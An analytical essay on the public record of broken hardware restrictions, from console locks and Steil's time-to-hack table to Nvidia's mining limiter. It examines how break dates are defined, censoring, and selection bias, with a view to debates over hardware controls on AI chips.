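# What the record of broken hardware restrictions shows about time and cost to break

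## The break record and the conclusions drawn from it

A hardware restriction is a limit built into a device that stops its owner from using it in ways that the maker or a regulator forbids. For example, some games consoles run only licensed games, and some phones install only approved applications. Hobbyists, academics, rival companies and pirates have been defeating, or "breaking", these restrictions since the 1980s. Conference talks, the trade press and court files describe which devices were broken, how quickly and at what cost. Engineers and policy writers cite this record as evidence of how long hardware restrictions last and how much they cost to break. Writers disagree about how much of a restriction has to fail before it counts as broken, so any figure for the time or cost of a break depends on the definition used.

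### Four families of restriction

Most of the cases belong to four families. A console lock makes a games machine check software for the maker's approval before running it. Copy protection ties a program or disc to something that ordinary copying cannot reproduce, such as a non-standard disc format or a dongle (a small plug-in device that the program queries as it runs). A trusted execution environment, or TEE, is a protected area of a processor meant to keep code and data safe even from the machine's owner. A mining limiter slows a graphics card when the card's software detects the calculations used to mine cryptocurrency.

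Companies install hardware restrictions mostly for commercial reasons. Console makers subsidise the machine and recover the money from games, as Anderson's textbook chapter *Copyright and DRM* (2020) explains, so they need to control which games run. Michael Steil's *17 Mistakes Microsoft Made in the Xbox Security System* (2005) lists what Microsoft wanted to keep off its console as the free operating system Linux, unlicensed software and copied games. Microsoft built one security system to stop all three, so a hobbyist who wanted only Linux had to defeat the same system as a pirate. Nvidia's motive for dividing its graphics cards in February 2021 is plain from the title of its announcement, cited in *Exploration of Cryptocurrency Mining-Specific GPUs in AI Applications* (2025): "GeForce is made for gaming, CMP is made to mine". CMP is a separate line of cards for miners. Trusted execution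 environments (TEEs) have a different use, which is to let an outside party rely on a machine's report of what it computed without seeing the data, according to *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

Console locks have the longest and best-documented history, and their design has changed a good deal. Prado's *Breaking the console* (2026), a history by an embedded-systems engineer, starts its account of serious locks with the Nintendo Entertainment System of 1985. Nintendo put a chip in the console and a matching chip in every licensed cartridge. Both chips generated the same sequence of bits, and if the sequences diverged, the console reset itself once a second. Sony's PlayStation of 1994 instead checked for a signal near the inner edge of the disc that consumer CD writers could not reproduce. Neither console checked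 the game code itself, so anyone who got past the chip or the disc check could run any software.

Microsoft's 2001 Xbox checked code through a chain of trust. The chain starts in the boot ROM, the unchangeable first code a chip runs. The boot ROM verifies the bootloader, which then verifies the kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel accepts only software with a valid digital signature, which nobody can produce without the maker's secret key. Every later check depends on the boot ROM, which the maker cannot correct in machines it has already sold. In 2018 Kate Temkin and the ReSwitched team disclosed a boot ROM flaw in the Nintendo Switch, and Nintendo could remove it only by changing the chip in later consoles.

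An exploit is a program or a crafted input that uses a flaw to make a device do what its restriction forbids. For example, the Twilight Hack for Nintendo's Wii was a saved game that gave the hero's horse a name too long for its allotted memory. The name overflowed that memory, which let the console run code from a memory card. Many owners used the hack for homebrew, software that hobbyists write and run on a locked device without the maker's permission.

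### Why people now cite the record

Several groups want to put such restrictions into the specialised chips that train and run AI systems. CNAS proposed a security module that would block a chip from operating without a current licence. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorts 20 hardware mechanisms for monitoring, verification and enforcement by how close each is to deployment. The US Chip Security Act would require a way to verify the location of exported AI chips. It is one of three chip-security bills under consideration for the Senate's annual defence bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

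Both supporters and critics of hardware controls on AI chips cite past restrictions. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), which favours such controls, describes hardware security measures as having "generally proven quite secure". Rohlf (2024) likens the proposals to digital rights management (DRM), the technology that limits the copying of music and films, and expects an adversary to find and use any flaw. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) calls the record "mixed at best". It cites a graduate student who used a laptop to break Intel's Trusted Platform Module, a certified security component, in 2020, but also the iPhone, where publicly known methods now work only on phones that have gone several years without an update. The reliability of such a short verdict depends on the cases behind it, and one of the most widely seen lists of cases is a single conference slide.

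### Steil's table

Steil and Domke gave the lecture *Why Silicon-Based Security is still that hard* on 28 December 2007 at the Chaos Communication Congress, an annual gathering of hackers, then held in Berlin. Felix Domke described how he had hacked the Xbox 360. In a small part of the lecture, Steil argued that "Linux Is Inevitable" and showed a slide listing twelve devices and how long each had taken to hack. In 2010 he reprinted the slide, along with a revised version, in a blog post, *Playstation 3 Hacking*. The table below combines the two versions and condenses the longest entries on security. Its last column gives the hackers' motive, followed by the side effect after a semicolon, both as of 2010.

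| Device | Year | Security | Time to hack, 2007 table | Time to hack, 2010 table | Motive; side effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlayStation 2 | 1999 | ? | ? | ? | piracy |
| dbox2 | 2000 | signed kernel | 3 months | 3 months | Linux; pay-TV decoding |
| GameCube | 2001 | encrypted boot | 12 months | 12 months | homebrew; piracy |
| Xbox | 2001 | encrypted/signed bootup, signed executables | 4 months | 4 months | Linux, homebrew; piracy |
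| iPod | 2001 | checksum | <12 months | <12 months | Linux |
| DS | 2004 | signed/encrypted executables | 6 months | 6 months | homebrew; piracy |
| PSP | 2004 | signed bootup/executables | 2 months | 2 months | homebrew; piracy |
| Xbox 360 | 2005 | bootup and executables, each encrypted and signed; RAM encryption; hypervisor; eFuses | 12 months | 12 months | Linux, homebrew; leaked keys |
| PlayStation 3 | 2006 | bootup and executables, each encrypted and signed; hypervisor; eFuses; isolated SPU | not yet | 4 years | piracy, homebrew |
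| Wii | 2006 | encrypted bootup | 1 month | 1 month | Linux; piracy |
| AppleTV | 2007 | signed bootloader | 2 weeks | 2 weeks | Linux; Front Row piracy |
| iPhone | 2007 | signed/encrypted bootup/executables ("?" in 2007) | 1 month | 11 days | homebrew, SIM-lock; piracy |
| iPad | 2010 | signed/encrypted bootup/executables | (not listed) | 1 day | homebrew; piracy |

Some of the entries need explaining. The dbox2 was a pay-television receiver, and the DS and PSP were handheld consoles. A checksum, the only protection listed for the iPod, detects altered data, but unlike a signature it needs no secret key, so anyone who knows the method can compute a new one. A hypervisor is a program that runs beneath the operating system and limits what the operating system can access. eFuses are tiny fuses on the chip that burn permanently, so a manufacturer can use them to stop a console from returning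 to an older, flawed version of its software. The isolated SPU is a coprocessor in the PlayStation 3 with private memory that the rest of the machine cannot read.

Between the two versions, the PlayStation 3 went from "not yet" to "4 years", and the iPad was added at one day. The iPhone's time fell from a month to 11 days. Hackers had already opened the iPhone before the 2007 lecture, so this change corrected an old figure rather than recording a new event. The table appeared again on 29 December 2010 in the slides for *Console Hacking 2010* (bushing, marcan and colleagues, 2010). They include a second figure for the PlayStation 3, 12 months, which counts from a different starting point, with the note "hacked after it was closed".

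These numbers circulated well outside the congress. The trade site GamesIndustry.biz reported that the Xbox 360 had been broken within a year and the Wii after one month. In *Wikileaks Movie "The Fifth Estate" pirated my "Xbox Hacking" Slides*, Steil counted at least 14 of the slides in a 2013 feature film about Julian Assange.

### The lessons people took from it

Steil's main conclusion was that locked systems are always hacked. He wrote in *Playstation 3 Hacking* that "in the history of mankind" no popular system that runs only certain software had escaped a hack that let it run arbitrary code. Prado and Anderson make narrower claims. Prado says that sufficiently complex systems are eventually broken, given enough resources and motivation. Anderson says that "kids with debuggers will always break your scheme eventually", but only of software copy protection that keeps no critical part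 in an uncopiable place, such as a dongle or a remote server.

The qualifications in these statements make them hard to disprove. If a locked device survives, a defender of the rule can reply that the device was not popular enough or that nobody was motivated enough to break it. Steil came close to conceding this himself. Sony originally let PlayStation 3 owners install Linux through a feature named "Other OS", and he thought the console would have been the first system never to be hacked if Sony had not withdrawn that feature. On that account, a break is inevitable only where a maker denies skilled people something they want.

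He also concluded that devices with better security took longer to hack, which he called "a pretty clear correlation." Some rows on the slide support this. The Xbox 360, with five kinds of protection, lasted a year, while the Wii, with only an encrypted start-up listed, lasted a month. But the slide doesn't score the quality of security, so the correlation rests on a reader's impression of the listed features, and several rows fit it badly. The iPod, with only a checksum, is listed as lasting up to a year. The iPhone lasted 11 days and the iPad one day, though both had signed and encrypted software throughout.

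Steil suggested that the weakly protected GameCube took 12 months to break because hackers were busy with the more powerful Xbox, which came out at about the same time. He said newer devices were broken faster "probably" because more people had taken up hacking. Both explanations are plausible, but they depend on how many people were trying to break each device, which the table does not record. The table alone therefore cannot show whether a device lasted because its protection was strong or because few people tried to break it.

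A later console, the Xbox One, supports the idea better. Microsoft released it in 2013, and in 2026 Markus Gaasedelen demonstrated what TechSpot called the first public, reproducible breach of its hardware-level defences. That gap of about twelve years is far longer than any on Steil's slide, but it measures only the time to a hardware-level breach. Prado notes that researchers had already published attacks on the console's operating system in 2024.

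Steil also concluded that hackers wanted Linux or homebrew, and that piracy followed as a side effect. The table's first row is an exception, listing piracy as the motive for hacking the PlayStation 2. Readers of the blog post also objected. One, who claimed to have written a console hack, admitted developing it for piracy and adding anti-piracy features as cover. Domke argued that commercial sellers usually arrive after hobbyists have done the original work. The dispute is relevant to how long a lock takes to break, because a lock that attracts only pirates may face different attackers from one that also annoys Linux enthusiasts.

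### What one row records

Each row of the table is an attempt at a time-to-break observation, which has four parts: a device, a start date *S* (usually the release date), an event (the break, under a stated definition) on date *B*, and an end of observation *E*, the last date on which anyone checked. If the break came before *E*, the time to break is *T* = *B* − *S*. Otherwise, we know only that *T* is greater than *E* − *S*. For the 2007 slide, *E* is the day of the lecture, 28 December 2007.

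| Row in the 2007 table | Start | Event by 28 December 2007 | What the row establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xbox, "4 months" | 2001 | yes | *T* = 4 months |
| PlayStation 3, "not yet" | 2006 | no | *T* is longer than about a year |
| PlayStation 2, "?" | 1999 | yes, at an unknown date | *T* is shorter than nine years |

The Xbox row is complete because the break happened before observation ended. The PlayStation 3 row is right-censored, meaning that observation ended before a break happened and only a minimum time is known. Even if the console was released on the last day of 2006, it had gone almost a year without a break by the date of the lecture. That minimum is information about how long the lock lasted, although the cell contains no number of months.

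Steil put a question mark beside the PlayStation 2 instead of the time taken to hack it. He evidently regarded the console as broken, since he listed a motive for the hack. The years alone give only a loose upper limit on the time, and even the starting year is doubtful, because Steil dated the console to 1999 and Prado dates it to 2000. Leaving out both "?" and "not yet" as missing data would discard one break of unknown timing and one lock that had demonstrably survived.

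With enough observations of this kind, a statistician can estimate the break rate, or hazard, which is the chance per unit of time that somebody breaks a restriction that has held so far. The breaks in the table are all public, meaning that somebody has published, openly sold or demonstrated them. A private break is known to its finders but not to the public.

Estimates of time and cost to break based on this record could be wrong for four reasons. The definition of a break may differ between devices. The people who compiled the record may have chosen devices because their breaks were famous. They may also have left out restrictions that nobody has broken. Some people who broke a restriction may have kept the break private, either temporarily or permanently.

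## Decide what counts as a break and when the clock starts

In the best-documented cases, people disagree about both when the clock starts and when the break happened. Some writers count a console as broken when a hacker gains access to its memory, others when copied games run. Most start the clock on the release date, but Steil once started it almost three years later. Depending on which published dates are used, the PlayStation 3 took anywhere from 11 to 49 months to break.

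### Seven events that people call a break

Hackers and journalists use "hacked", "cracked" and "broken" for at least seven different events.

| Event | What somebody has shown |
|---|---|
| Secret read out | A key or protected code has left the device |
| Pirated copies running | The device plays a copied game |
| Unsigned code running | The device runs code without the maker's signature, perhaps with limited access |
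| Full control | Unsigned code can read and change everything on the device |
| Control that survives updates | The maker cannot remove the access with new software |
| A method ordinary owners can use | An owner needs no special skill or equipment |
| A method that works on every model | No version of the hardware on sale is immune |

The first four events describe how far someone got into a device. The others describe how durable the method is and how many people can use it. The events do not happen in a fixed order, so each needs its own date. For example, a console can play copied games while all its signature checks still work, and a hacker can take over its most privileged software but still be unable to run them.

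Laboratory attacks on trusted execution environments usually aim to read out a secret, and the PlayStation 5 leak also exposed secret keys. The Xbox One's two dates, 2024 and 2026, also mark different events.

### The PlayStation 3: 38, 45 or 49 months

Sony released the PlayStation 3 in November 2006. Owners could run unsigned code from the first day, because the Other OS feature let them install Linux. The hypervisor blocked Linux from using parts of the machine, including the 3D graphics. According to bushing and colleagues (the fail0verflow team), some users found a way around the graphics limit, and Sony closed it with an update. Steil did not count this as a break, although it defeated a limit that Sony had set.

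The press first reported a break in January 2010. George Hotz, a 20-year-old known for unlocking the iPhone, announced that he could read and write all of the PlayStation 3's memory and had hypervisor-level access to its processor. LinuxSecurity's *three years later the ps3 gets hacked* quotes his count of "3 years, 2 months, 11 days", or 38 months from release. In The Register's *Once impenetrable PS3 cracked wide open* (2010), published on 25 January, he said the method took about 15 minutes, often failed and was not ready for release. He released it within days, as Darknet's *Playstation 3 (PS3) Finally Hacked & Exploit Released* (2010) reported on 27 January.

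Hotz had gained deep access to the console, but other people could do little with his method. bushing and colleagues called it "kind of an academic hack". It needed awkward hardware, and people who used it to copy the hypervisor's code did not know what to do with the result. Steil wrote in *Playstation 3 Hacking* that it had not led to a working hack of the security system. Hotz disagreed. In a later post quoted by the games site Gameranx, he reported that he could make the isolated coprocessors decrypt Sony's files, which he believed "defeats the last technical argument against the PS3 being hacked".

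In August 2010, 45 months after the console's release, the Australian company OzMods announced PSJailbreak, a USB dongle that let owners play copied games and run homebrew. The dongle took over the kernel but neither the hypervisor nor the isolated coprocessor, so it gave less access than Hotz's method. That access was enough for piracy because the hypervisor did not check which games the kernel ran. A fail0verflow speaker said that someone could break "20% of the security" and do everything Sony wanted to prevent. Sony blocked the dongle with a software update, and hackers then found a way to put older software back on the console.

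The fail0verflow talk followed on 29 December 2010, 49 months after release. The team had worked out several of the private keys Sony uses to sign software, because Sony had reused a number that should have been random for each signature. The console accepts software signed with those keys as Sony's own. The slides by bushing and colleagues describe the chain of trust as broken for all consoles sold so far. But the team did not yet have the keys for games or the hypervisor, and its demonstration was not ready in time. Hotz published the console's root key a few days later, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cryptography fail for Sony Playstation 3* (2011).

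| Event | First PlayStation 3 case | Months from release |
|---|---|---|
| Unsigned code running | Linux under Other OS, with Sony's permission | 0 |
| Unsigned code running outside Other OS | Hotz, January 2010 | 38 |
| Secret read out | Hypervisor code, January 2010; signing keys, December 2010 | 38; 49 |
| Full control | Hotz, January 2010, or fail0verflow if the isolated coprocessor has to run the hacker's code | 38 or 49 |
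| Pirated copies running | PSJailbreak, August 2010 | 45 |
| A method ordinary owners can use | PSJailbreak, August 2010 | 45 |
| Control that survives updates | fail0verflow, by its own account, December 2010 | 49 |
| A method that works on every model | fail0verflow, by its own account, December 2010 | 49 |

Steil's entry of "4 years" fits two of these dates, since 45 and 49 months both round to four years. His blog post describes the dongle and does not mention the December talk, so he evidently meant the dongle. GamesIndustry.biz's *Hackers destroy PS3 security in response to OtherOS removal* dated the end of "a four year period of impenetrability" to the talk, though it also describes the August dongle. The two sources therefore give the same figure for different events.

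### Whether to start the clock in September 2009

In September 2009 Sony began selling a slimmer PlayStation 3 without Other OS. In April 2010 it removed the feature from older consoles through an update that owners needed for online play. Steil's second figure for the console is 12 months, counted from when the system was closed. The dongle came about 11 months after the slim model, and the talk came about 15 months after it.

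The argument for the later start is that nobody can tell how strong a lock is until someone attacks it. If Linux satisfied the people with the skill to break the console, the console's first 34 months on sale are little evidence of how strong the lock was. Steil pointed out that 12 months is about how long the Xbox 360, which had a similar security system, took to break. Hotz's timing also fits the later start. He said the work took him five weeks, so he must have begun around December 2009, about three months after the slim model appeared. One reader of Steil's post wrote that Hotz was looking for holes that the slim model might share.

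The argument's weakness is that nobody measured how much effort hackers made before September 2009. The workaround for the graphics limit dates from that period, so they made some. Other OS also offered nothing to people who wanted copied games, and the dongle was a commercial product aimed largely at them. Several of Steil's readers doubted that the removal of Linux had prompted the dongle, because such a device takes months to develop and sell.

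Work on the older consoles probably also helped. Because bushing and colleagues found no technical reason why the slim model could not run Linux, much of what hackers had learned since 2006 would have carried over. Other OS may have given them a way in. Hotz ran his coprocessor experiment from inside it, and one reader said Hotz had found his original exploit there too.

Steil also moved the start date after he knew the result, and only for the row that fitted his pattern worst. By the same reasoning he should have restarted the clock for the GameCube, which he believed hackers had neglected at first, but he still counted its 12 months from release. An analyst who can choose a start date for each device after seeing the outcome can make almost any row fit the pattern.

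September 2009 is still a reasonable start date for the slim model, which blocked something the original allowed. Each model can have its own row and release date. This keeps the 34 months in the data and lets readers decide how much weight to give them.

### The Xbox 360's disc drive

The Xbox 360, released in November 2005, relied on its DVD drive to report whether a disc was genuine. Hackers rewrote the drive's firmware, the software stored inside it, so that the drive always reported a genuine disc. On 19 March 2006 Engadget's *Xbox 360 DVD firmware hacked* (2006) described a video of a copied game running on a modified console. The team responsible called this the "first Xbox 360 hack" but did not release the firmware. On 15 May Hackaday's *xbox 360 dvd firmware hack* (2006) reported that a hacker named Commodore4Eva had released firmware for one of the console's two makes of drive.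 On 15 June Gear Live's *Second Xbox 360 Firmware Hack Released* (2006) reported a version for the other.

An Xbox 360 with modified firmware still ran only software that Microsoft had signed. In a statement reprinted by Williamson (2006) in *Microsoft respond to Xbox 360 firmware hack*, Microsoft said that "The core security system has not been broken" but conceded that people could now play illegally copied games. Gizmodo called the console "cracked" in *Xbox 360 Cracked, In a Roundabout Way*. Both descriptions were accurate, because Microsoft was describing the signature checks and Gizmodo was describing the copied games.

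Hackers took longer to run their own code. The last three rows below come from the dated timeline in the security advisory *Xbox 360 Hypervisor Privilege Escalation Vulnerability* (Anonymous Hacker, 2007).

| Date | Event | Months from release |
|---|---|---|
| 19 March 2006 | Press reports a video of a copied game | 4 |
| 15 May 2006 | Press reports the release of firmware for one make of drive | 6 |
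| 15 June 2006 | Press reports the release of firmware for the other make | 7 |
| 16 November 2006 | Finders privately run unsigned code with hypervisor privileges | 12 |
| 30 December 2006 | Finders demonstrate it in public | 13 |
| 28 February 2007 | Finders publish the full details | 15 |

Microsoft introduced the flaw with a software update on 31 October 2006 and removed it on 9 January 2007. The finders had a working proof 16 days after the flaw appeared, when the console had been on sale for almost a year. Part of the 12 months in Steil's table therefore passed before the flaw existed.

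Steil's 12 months excludes the drive hack, and the fail0verflow speakers also exclude it. They acknowledged that hackers had completely defeated the drives and that the speakers could have marked the whole console as broken. They did not because "we don't care about piracy" and they wanted to run their own code. That definition makes sense for a homebrew programmer, but a games publisher who took 12 months from the table would be wrong by eight months about when copied games first ran.

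Readers argued over this in the comments under *Playstation 3 Hacking*. One, named Dave, asked how Steil could say that people had hacked the console for Linux when the first hack only allowed copied games. Dave said homebrew "didn't become a reality" until late 2009 or early 2010, and then only on a limited number of consoles. By that measure, ordinary owners would have waited about four years for a method. Domke replied that Steil had "simply ignored the DVD hack" because it was separate from the one that allowed homebrew, but he accepted that the drive might deserve its own row.

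Another reader objected that the hypervisor hack had relied on the modified drive. Domke answered that the modified drive was the most convenient method but not a necessary one. The same reader asked why a hypervisor hack set the date for the Xbox 360 when Hotz's did not set it for the PlayStation 3. Domke's reply did not address this, but Steil's explanation was that Hotz's approach had not led to a working hack. If a break has to be usable, though, the Xbox 360's date should arguably move later too, because the December 2006 demonstration gave ordinary owners nothing to use.

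The Wii's entry of one month raises a similar problem. The speaker known as bushing said he gave the first demonstration of unsigned code on the Wii at the 2007 congress, about 13 months after the console's release, so the one-month entry must refer to something else. The only earlier break the speakers mention is the drive chip, an add-on that let the Wii play copied games almost from the start. If Steil counted drive chips, he accepted for the Wii the kind of break he ignored for the Xbox 360. But his table gives Linux as the motive, so he may have had another event in mind.

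### Nvidia's mining limiter

Miners of the cryptocurrency Ethereum earn money by repeating a calculation as fast as they can, and the number of runs per second is called the hash rate. *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (Wuebbling, 2021) announced a limiter that would cut the hash rate of Nvidia's new RTX 3060 graphics card by around half. The card went on sale on 25 February 2021.

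Nvidia itself accidentally removed the limit. In the second week of March it gave developers a test driver, the software through which a computer controls the card, that lacked part of the limiter. Rumours of a bypass had no substance until 15 March, according to bit-tech's *GeForce RTX 3060 hash rate unleashed by development driver* (2021). Nvidia withdrew the driver, but copies were already circulating, and the card accepted them because they carried Nvidia's signature. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*, judged the limiter "not completely broken". Some of its checks still worked, and the driver was for Windows, while industrial miners preferred Linux.

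Nvidia then strengthened the limiter and extended it to more cards. AnandTech's *NVIDIA To Extend Ethereum Throttle to GeForce RTX 3080* lists release dates of mid-May 2021 for the revised RTX 3060 and late May for three other limited models. Those three models did not work with older drivers that lacked the limiter.

The next bypasses came from developers of mining software. De Maesschalck (2021), in *NBMiner squeezes 70 percent ETH performance out of NVIDIA GeForce RTX 30*, reported on 16 August that NBMiner had raised the cards to about 70 percent of their full hash rate. The limiter had cut them to about 50 percent, so NBMiner recovered roughly two-fifths of the loss. Another program, T-Rex, left the limit on Ethereum in place and used the rest of the card's capacity to mine a second currency at the same time.

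The mining company NiceHash announced a full unlock of Nvidia's mining limiter on 7 May 2022. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's LHR Limiter Has Fallen, But Gamers Shouldn't Worry* tested it on an RTX 3080 Ti, whose hash rate rose from 77 million hashes per second to between 108 and 110 million. The unlock did not work on Linux or on two models with a newer version of the limiter. PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked* noted mixed results from users of other cards. On 19 May NiceHash reached a 90 percent unlock on the two remaining models, according to TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Unlocks 90% of LHRv3 Restriction for NVIDIA GPUs* (2022).

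| Event | Date | Time from 25 February 2021 | Time from late May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers confirm that Nvidia's own driver lifts the limit | 15 March 2021 | 18 days | before the start |
| NBMiner restores about 70 percent | 16 August 2021 | almost 6 months | under 3 months |
| NiceHash restores 100 percent on most cards | 7 May 2022 | 14 months | about 11 months |
| NiceHash restores 90 percent on the last two models | 19 May 2022 | almost 15 months | almost 12 months |

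Both 18 days and 14 months are correct, but they measure different events, so critics of such limits can cite the first and defenders the second. The 18-day figure doesn't show how hard the limiter was to attack, because nobody had to attack it. It is still evidence of how long a limiter lasts in practice, since makers will keep making mistakes and miners gained the same speed whoever was at fault. A record of breaks should therefore include the accidental release and label it as the maker's error.

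### Calendar time, units sold and hours of effort

All the figures so far count calendar time. Release dates and press reports are easy to find, so two people can check each other's count. But a month in which a thousand people attack a device counts the same as a month in which nobody does.

A clock based on units sold measures how many machines a break reaches, whereas a calendar clock stops as soon as one console runs unsigned code. For the Wii, bushing and colleagues cited sales of about 73 million consoles by the end of 2010. They estimated that Nintendo had built about 30 million of these before it corrected a flaw in the start-up code, and they counted one million users of their Homebrew Channel, a program for launching homebrew. By these figures, fewer than half of the consoles had the flaw, and about one owner in 73 used the channel. However, sales figures for the exact date of a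 break are rarely available.

Hours of attack effort would be the best clock for comparing the strength of two locks. The link to calendar time is a simple product:

*break rate per month = chance of a break per hour of effort × hours of effort per month*

Suppose a lock has a 1 in 5,000 chance of being broken in each hour that somebody works on it. If hackers together put in 100 hours a month, breaking it takes 50 months on average. If they put in 1,000 hours a month, the same lock takes five months. Steil roughly accounts for effort by starting the clock in September 2009, which amounts to assuming no effort until Sony removed Linux and steady effort afterwards.

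Almost nobody records the hours spent on a break. Hotz's five weeks is one of the few figures available, and he spent the first three trying to reach the memory directly before he settled on another approach. The figure leaves out the hours of everyone who tried the PlayStation 3 before him and gave up. Those hours belong in the total, because counting only the winner's hours makes any lock look weaker than it was. Domke made a related point in the comments, writing that a hacker has to be lucky and cannot spend a set amount to get a result. Calendar time is the only one of the three clocks that covers most of the record, so it has to be the main one, with units and hours noted wherever somebody has documented them.

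### A coding rule

In statistics, "coding" means turning descriptions into table entries. The following coding rule lets two people who read the same sources record the same date.

1. Write down the forbidden use before looking up any dates. If the maker forbids several uses, such as copied games and unapproved code, give each a row of its own.
2. Start the clock on the first day of retail sale anywhere. Open a new row only when the maker starts selling hardware with a different lock or with more uses forbidden. A software update does not open a new row.
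3. Stop the clock on the first day that somebody publicly achieves the forbidden use on retail hardware. A released method, a product, a live demonstration or a video counts, provided that someone outside the team confirmed the result then or later. An announcement alone does not count. For a limit on speed, require at least 90 percent of full speed.
4. If no source gives the day of the event, use the date of the earliest report. If only the month is known, enter the month.
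5. Note in separate columns any earlier private break, whether the maker caused the event by mistake, and the dates of other events from the list of seven.
6. If nobody has achieved the forbidden use, enter the last date on which somebody checked.

The rule requires outside confirmation because a claimed break can be fake. While miners were waiting for a full unlock of Nvidia's cards, someone offered one that turned out to be malware, Tom's Hardware reported. The 90 percent threshold is arbitrary, and 80 percent would also work, as long as the threshold is set before anyone looks at the results. The table below applies the rule to the three cases.

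| Restriction | Forbidden use | Start | Break | Time to break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xbox 360 | copied games | November 2005 | 19 March 2006 | 4 months |
| Xbox 360 | unapproved code | November 2005 | 30 December 2006 | 13 months |
| PlayStation 3, original | unapproved code outside Other OS | November 2006 | 27 January 2010 | 38 months |
| PlayStation 3, original | copied games | November 2006 | August 2010 | 45 months |
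| PlayStation 3, slim | any unapproved code | September 2009 | August 2010 | 11 months |
| Nvidia limiter, first version | full-speed mining | 25 February 2021 | 15 March 2021 (maker's mistake) | 18 days |
| Nvidia limiter, models added in late May 2021 | full-speed mining | late May 2021 | 7 May 2022 | about 11 months |

The measured time to break depends on how the forbidden use is worded. If the third row covered any code that exceeded Sony's limits, the early workaround for the graphics limit would count as the break, and the time would be much shorter than 38 months. The PlayStation 3 rows are also not independent, because the same dongle broke the restrictions in two of them. Treating them as separate evidence would overstate how much the record contains.

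Two people should fill in such a table separately and then compare dates. If any dates differ, they should reword the rule and code every row again. If they settled only the disputed row, they would be choosing its date after seeing the result, as Steil did with the PlayStation 3.

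## List the restrictions before looking at which were broken

The coding rule covers how to date a break, but not which devices to include. People who compile these tables tend to start with the devices they remember, and a device is easier to remember if it was broken. It is sounder to list the devices first, using a source compiled without regard to breaks, and then look up what happened to each one.

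### How fame selects cases

Breaks are recorded in conference talks, headlines and lawsuits, which a device that nobody breaks doesn't produce. A few unbroken devices become famous because people call them unhackable. The PlayStation 3 had that reputation until 2010, and the Xbox One kept it for much longer, but both were major consoles that many people wanted to open. If a console sold badly and nobody attacked it, its lock was neither broken nor called unhackable, so it drops out of the record.

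This is close to the reverse of the usual survivorship bias. In the standard example, an investor averages the returns of the funds on sale today and gets too high a figure because the worst funds have closed. With hardware restrictions, people remember the broken ones, and most of those missing from the record survived. An analyst who made the usual correction, searching for forgotten failures, would make the error larger.

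Fame also affects which break times people remember. A break on the day of release or after ten years makes news because the time is extreme, while a console opened quietly in its second year gets less attention. The average of the remembered times could therefore be too short or too long, even before accounting for the omission of restrictions that nobody has broken.

Even survivors that nobody attacked belong in the count if the question is how often restrictions hold in practice.

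### The effect on the share of broken devices

The size of the distortion depends on three numbers. Let *p* be the true share of restrictions that somebody has broken, *a* the chance that a broken one gets into the record, and *b* the chance that an unbroken one does. Then:

*observed broken share = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)*

The numerator counts the broken cases in the record, and the denominator counts all the cases in the record. Suppose hackers have broken 60 of 100 devices, so *p* = 0.6. If *a* = 0.9, the record includes 54 of the 60 broken devices. If *b* = 0.2, it includes 8 of the 40 unbroken ones. A reader sees 62 devices, 54 of them broken, and concludes that hackers break 87 percent of restrictions, when the true figure is 60 percent.

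The formula is simpler in terms of odds, the number of broken devices for each unbroken one:

*observed odds = true odds × (a / b)*

In the example, the true odds are 1.5 to 1 and *a*/*b* is 4.5, so the observed odds are 6.75 to 1. The error depends only on *a*/*b*, so a compiler who finds twice as many cases through the same news sites and conference talks will make the same error and be more confident in the result.

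### Steil's table as a sample

Steil's 2007 slide listed twelve devices, and hackers had broken all but the PlayStation 3, so the observed odds were 11 to 1. Nobody has measured *a* or *b* for the slide, but the formula gives the true share for any assumed ratio of the two.

| How much likelier a broken device was to reach the slide | True share broken |
|---|---|
| Equally likely | 92% |
| 2 times | 85% |
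| 4.5 times | 71% |
| 10 times | 52% |

These figures are rough because they rest on a single unbroken device. A second one would have halved the odds. By 2010 Steil's table contained no unbroken devices, so the formula gives no useful correction. Such a table could mean that hackers had broken every device, or that the compiler had left out the unbroken ones.

Steil gave no rule for choosing devices and left out Sega's Dreamcast. One commenter on *Playstation 3 Hacking* asked why, since people had hacked it without changing the hardware. Another remembered playing copied games on it from ordinary recordable discs and thought this explained the omission: "It's not hacking if that's how Sega sent it to us." A third mentioned the Utopia boot disc, which people used to start pirated games. The Dreamcast's lock had failed, so leaving it out made locks look slightly stronger than they were. If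 Steil had drawn up a list in advance, he would have had to include the Dreamcast and decide whether it counted as broken.

The time for the PlayStation 2 may be missing because commercial sellers broke it first. Domke named it as a probable exception to his rule that hobbyists come before commercial sellers. Hobbyists give talks with dated timelines, whereas people who sell piracy devices have less reason to publish one. If that is the explanation, the dated rows over-represent devices that attracted hobbyists.

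Steil's claim that every "popular system" gets hacked adds another filter, popularity. Popular devices attract more attackers, so a finding about them does not carry over to devices in general. A break can also change how popular a device is. The reader who asked about the Dreamcast believed that easy copying had "essentially killed the system". If that is right, someone who chose consoles by lifetime sales might leave out the Dreamcast because people had broken it. Sales in the first few months would be a safer measure.

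### How to build a sampling frame

A sampling frame is the list of all cases that could have been studied, drawn up without regard to outcome. Building one takes three decisions: a product class, a period and an inclusion rule. For consoles, the frame might be every home or handheld games console that

- checks software for the maker's approval before running it,
- first went on sale in Japan, Europe or North America between 2000 and 2015, and
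- sold at least 100,000 units in its first six months.

A researcher can apply each condition using sales records and technical descriptions without knowing whether anyone broke the console. The threshold of 100,000 is arbitrary, but it is explicit, so anyone can test a different one. It replaces the word "popular", which the person compiling the list could stretch after learning which consoles were broken. The period ends in 2015 so that hackers have had years to work on even the newest console.

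The researcher then has to search equally hard for every row. They can find the Wii's history in ten minutes, but finding a forgotten handheld's history may mean reading old forum posts in another language. If they give up on the handheld too soon, the bias towards famous cases returns.

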